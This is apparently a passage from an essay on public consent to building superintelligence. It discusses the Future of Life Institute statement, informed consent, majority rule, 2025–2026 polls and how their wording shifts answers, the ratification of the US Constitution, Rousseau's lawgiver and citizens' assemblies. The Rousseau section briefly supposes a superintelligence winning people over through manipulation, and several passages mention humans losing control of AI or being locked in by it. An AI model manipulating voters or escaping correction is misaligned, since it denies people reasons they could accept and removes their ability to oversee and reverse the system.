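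The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 32,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The two conditions correspond to Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy, since a system could be safe and still lack the public's agreement.

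The signatories did not define buy-in, which might mean a favourable poll, an act of Congress or a referendum in every country. Dean Ball objected that enforcing such a ban might take a global body with dangerous powers. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is fair for a statement of principle, but a developer trying to meet the condition would still need to know what counts as buy-in.

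Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete that companies consult the public about how to build AI but never about whether to build it. He cites an exercise in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Lovely calls the exercise little more than market research because the company decided whether and how to use the answers. He asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. Amodei has said that elected legislatures might one day help write Claude's principles, but that they are too slow to do so now.

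### Whether anyone can give informed consent

One objection is that people cannot consent to a society that nobody can describe. Simmons says that consent binds only when it is free and informed, and L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that people cannot have the most important information beforehand.

Doctors have faced a similar problem when seeking consent to untried treatments. In 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist dying of heart failure, became the first person to receive a permanent artificial heart, and he lived for another 112 days. His doctors could not tell him what living with it would be like, but his consent was informed because he understood how little anyone knew. They explained this in an 11-page consent form, which he signed twice, and gave him a key that could turn the machine off.

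Builders could treat the public the same way by publishing their own estimates of the risks and admitting what they can't predict. But Clark was already dying, and he had a key that let him stop the machine. A payroll clerk with a tolerable life has less reason to take the chance, and she can't back out if the change is irreversible.

If informed consent is impossible, that would not by itself permit builders to go ahead without it. When researchers cannot get valid consent for a dangerous experiment on healthy adults, they normally have to abandon it. So this objection supports critics of superintelligence at least as much as it supports the companies.

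### Vetoes and frightened voters

Requiring everyone's actual consent would also let one stubborn person block everyone else. If 300 adults in a village each independently have a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and among eight billion people someone would almost certainly refuse.

In Locke's theory, the people who form a political community must all agree to join it, and after that the majority decides. The clerk might therefore accept a decision by her country's voters or legislature. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain how to choose the size of the majority required. A higher threshold makes a decision less likely to harm people who opposed it, but makes agreement slower and harder to reach. An irreversible decision could do more harm than most, which is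 a reason to require more than a simple majority.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that would pause the training of AI systems above a certain size and ban superintelligence. Both bills are still in committee, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If Congress voted on them, Americans could later remove the representatives who made the decision. But the vote could not supply the agreement of people in Kenya or Indonesia, because they share no political community with Americans in which a majority could decide for everyone.

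Townhall objects that frightened voters would reject nearly every advance, because most people cannot imagine much beyond what already exists. Voters do sometimes reject good changes, as Swiss men did in 1959 when they refused women the federal vote. But in 2015 Irish voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38%, although no country had introduced it by popular vote before. American voters blocked many data centres in November 2026, when they decided on about 45 local measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones. But the main worries Landes reports, which were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, concerned effects that people could look up rather than the unknown.

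Townhall also concedes that voting lets people agree to be governed and remove rulers who fail them, so it would keep democracy for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. That is a good reason to release a new phone without a referendum, but not a system that might set taxes and command armies, since such a system would hold power.

### Whether people consent by using AI

Townhall adds that the market already gives people a say, because companies prosper only if customers want what they sell. Locke argued similarly that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language does not consent to his government by staying in his country, just as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by not jumping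 into the sea.

The clerk's position is similar if her employer has installed an AI system and expects her to use it. She can resign, but the next firm will have installed one too. Even if she likes the system, using it does not express a view about a future superintelligence.

Surveys support Hume's side. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42% thought it was good for society, so at least 8% saw a benefit to themselves but not to society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of people who never used it.

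### Whether refusal also imposes a future

The strongest case against a general veto is that refusing also harms people who never agreed to it, such as the clerk's father, who has dementia and could miss out on a cure. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a September 2026 interview, Amodei opposed a complete ban partly because people would never get the medical cures AI might bring. He also thought authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway.

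Defenders of consent can reply that failing to help someone is usually less serious than exposing him to a new danger, and that voters can lift a pause later. These replies have some merit, but they don't remove the harm of delay. Suppose 3 million people would die because a one-year pause delayed cures, but the extra year of safety work would lower the chance of killing all eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, the pause would save lives on average if it lowered that chance by more than 0.0375 percentage points (3 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who expects a smaller reduction has a serious objection to the pause.

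Building superintelligence and refusing to build it both impose a future on people who don't want it, so either choice needs justification. This weakens the case for a personal veto but strengthens the case for deciding together, since it is hard to see why a handful of executives should make the choice. The possibility that another country will build superintelligence is also a reason to seek an agreement with that country, but it does not show that anybody has consented.

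### What people say in polls

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but usually about its pace or regulation. The main survey about superintelligence itself is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its result needs checking against other polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked about speed, and Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between policies.

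Concern about AI was high in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of extinction. That month, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* asked whether slowing AI down would be good or bad. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the pace of development and offered four answers. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC also asked about pace, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports their results.

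| Source | Dates | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | Develop superhuman AI only once it is proven safe, or never: 64%. As quickly as possible: 5% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly: 63%. About right: 19%. Too slowly: 2%. Not sure: 16% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safeguards 78%, no regulation 8%. Required safeguards 66%, ban 21% |
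| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little: 68%. About right: 22%. Too much: 8% |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Four days to 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good: 55%. Bad: 13% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 Sept 2026 | 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47% |
| Fortune (AP-NORC) | Published 8 Oct 2026 | US adults | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% |

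The dates and sample for the Quinnipiac poll come from a Korean news report, 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Another 14% of respondents wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to an Egyptian report, El Balad's *استطلاع*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

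These pollsters had different sponsors and used different methods, so the Future of Life Institute probably did not manufacture the public's caution. Few Americans seem to want the fastest possible development, but what they want instead is much less clear.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, although the decision would affect everyone. In one of the few recent polls from elsewhere, researchers surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% thought fears of losing control of AI were definitely or probably justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated.

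### How wording changes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred required safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. These answers are consistent, since most voters seem to rank safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Campaigners on either side could quote only the comparison that favours them, but either result would be misleading without the other.

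Support for banning data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted a local ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

Questions that offer no alternative tend to produce the largest majorities. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The 21% who preferred a ban had to choose it over safeguards, and that ban also covered less powerful systems. The 82% figure does not show that four-fifths of voters would support a ban that required them to give something up.

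A pollster can also change the result by combining answers. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe and people who would never allow it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of that survey, puts the second group at 30%, which leaves roughly 34% in the first. The two groups disagree about whether a safe superintelligence would be acceptable, which is the question a defender of a new society most needs to answer.

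Respondents in that survey had just read a description of superhuman AI, including the view that it might arrive within weeks of expert-level AI. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but people might have answered differently after reading something else. The results also suggest that objections don't come only from people who know little about AI. Of those who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never built, compared with 49% of those who scored badly.

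Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying that AI was moving too fast, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's figures leave room for hardly any unsure respondents. AP-NORC had more people in both of the other categories. The surveys were seven months apart, so opinion may have changed, but some of AP-NORC's respondents may have picked an answer only because they had to.

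Some people will give opinions even about things that do not exist. George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third of respondents took a position on it. Nobody has lived in a society with superintelligence, so some answers about it may be pseudo-opinions too.

Annenberg's researchers interviewed a group of people, then interviewed most of them again about four months later. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. Many people had evidently not made up their minds, since the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.55, where 1 would mean that the ranking of people from most to least opposed had not changed.

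Consent is something a person does, knowing that it changes what others may do to her, so even a perfectly worded poll would not be consent. If the clerk tells a pollster that she likes her neighbour's plan for an extension, she has not given him permission to build on her land. A sample of 1,000 people also has no authority to agree for everyone else. Polls are better evidence that people have not consented, because a company that says the public has tacitly agreed has to explain why so many people say the opposite when asked.

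### Ratifying a constitution without a close model

The public has occasionally voted on a political order with no close precedent. In September 1787, delegates in Philadelphia finished drafting a constitution for a republic far larger than any they knew of. Many educated people agreed with Montesquieu that a republic could survive only in a small territory.

James Madison answered them that November in *Federalist No. 14*, one of a series of newspaper essays in support of the plan. He argued that they had confused republics with direct democracies. Citizens who make laws in person have to live close together, but a republic can extend as far as its representatives can travel. Delegates from the most remote states had been attending Congress for years, and national assemblies had met in countries as large as Germany and Poland.

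Madison then answered the objection that the Constitution was novel. He praised the leaders of the American Revolution for creating governments with "no model on the face of the globe", and asked readers to trust their own good sense and experience over blind reverence for the past. He added that breaking up the union would be a far more alarming novelty than the Constitution.

His argument relied on precedents for the parts of a system that had no precedent as a whole. Americans had elected assemblies, written state constitutions and watched a weak Congress fail to collect money. A defender of superintelligence could try the same method, but would lack precedents for some of the most important parts. For example, nobody has experience of an official far more intelligent than everyone who might want to remove it.

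The states could have rejected the US Constitution, and the result was in doubt. Voters in each state chose delegates to a special convention, and the Constitution would take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. Under the previous rules a single state could block any amendment, and Rhode Island had used this power to stop a federal import duty. Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168, after supporters agreed to recommend amendments, and Virginia by 89 to 79. North Carolina and Rhode Island stayed out at first, and the Constitution did not bind them until they joined, an option nobody would have in a world with superintelligence.

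Most people who had to live under the Constitution had no part in ratifying it. Enslaved people, Native Americans and nearly all women could not vote for delegates, and many states excluded poor men. The historian Charles Beard later guessed that about 160,000 people had voted. The 1790 census counted 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of whom were enslaved. The process failed the standard of public justification because enslaved people had overwhelming reason to reject a constitution that protected slavery.

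The power to amend the Constitution made up for part of this. The promise of amendments won over some opponents, and the states ratified ten of them, the Bill of Rights, by the end of 1791. But slavery ended throughout the country only in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, and women gained a constitutional right to vote only in 1920. Later generations could correct the founders' mistakes, but they did so very slowly and not always peacefully. A society locked in by superintelligent systems might not have that power.

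Those later generations had never agreed to the Constitution either. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that this would cause constant instability, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. That inference is reasonable as long as people can change the law, but if they can't, leaving it in place isn't evidence that they accept it.

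### Citizens whom the new order has not yet formed

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that good laws need citizens who can see past their private interests, but that people become such citizens by living under good laws. A new society would therefore need these citizens before its laws had formed them.

The clerk could face this problem too. Suppose a society without paid work goes well only if people have learned to value leisure, and they learn this only by living in one. They may reject something that would have suited them if they vote now, but by the time of a later vote the new society will already have shaped them.

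Rousseau's solution was a lawgiver, an exceptional founder who designs the institutions. He wrote that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that understood all human passions and felt none of them. People who are not yet good citizens cannot follow the lawgiver's reasons, so the lawgiver claims that the laws come from the gods. This looks like manipulation, and a superintelligence that won people over this way would not have given them reasons they could accept.

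But Rousseau also gave the lawgiver no power to rule. Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's institutions, gave up his throne before making laws, and Rousseau insisted that only a free vote of the people could make a proposal binding. An AI system could fill this limited role by drafting institutions it would have no part in running. Voters would still need some protection from its persuasive abilities, such as hearing from opponents with equally capable advisers.

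The American founding suggests that people can prepare for a new society before they consent to it. Those who voted on the Constitution in 1787 and 1788 had learned self-government in town meetings and colonial assemblies, so they were already partly the kind of citizens it required. People could prepare for a society with less work in a similar way, by shortening the working week for some years before deciding whether to go further. This approach does not work for changes that cannot be made in stages.

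### Citizens' councils

People answer polls before they have considered the question, and the millions who vote in a referendum have little time to study it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a citizens' council on AI. Members of such councils are usually chosen by lot and hear from experts and advocates on different sides before making recommendations.

There is good evidence that ordinary people can do this. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend of discussion. By the end, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

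The best-known national example is Ireland's assembly on abortion. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the law. Of those who voted, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason. This surprised many politicians, but it was in line with the 2018 referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Those voters had far longer to think about the question than survey respondents do.

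Voters do not always follow a citizens' assembly's recommendation. In 2004, 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. In a second referendum four years later, support fell to 39%. Political scientists who surveyed voters before the first referendum found that many knew little about the proposed system, and that learning about the assembly made people more likely to support the proposal. An assembly can give people a reason to trust a proposal, but its members' agreement does not count as the public's agreement.

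Both assemblies could study precedents. The Irish citizens could ask how abortion laws worked in other countries, and the British Columbians could look at elections in Ireland. A council on superintelligence could learn what experts disagree about, but it could not call a witness who had lived in the society it was considering. Its discussions would therefore help more with questions of value, such as how large a risk to accept for cures, than with predicting how the society would turn out.

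A small council can also leave out the people with the strongest objection. If 150 members are chosen by lot, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 22% chance of being left out (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they have to know in advance who will be affected. Many people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics.

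The most common weakness of these consultations is their lack of power. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". After the convention finished its work in 2020, his government rejected or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In 2023 Meta and researchers at Stanford consulted about 1,500 people in four countries on how AI chatbots should behave, which is the kind of consultation Lovely complains about.

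In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for larger citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. A council on AI with the same power over its agenda could ask whether anyone should build a superintelligence, even if no company or government wanted to raise the question.
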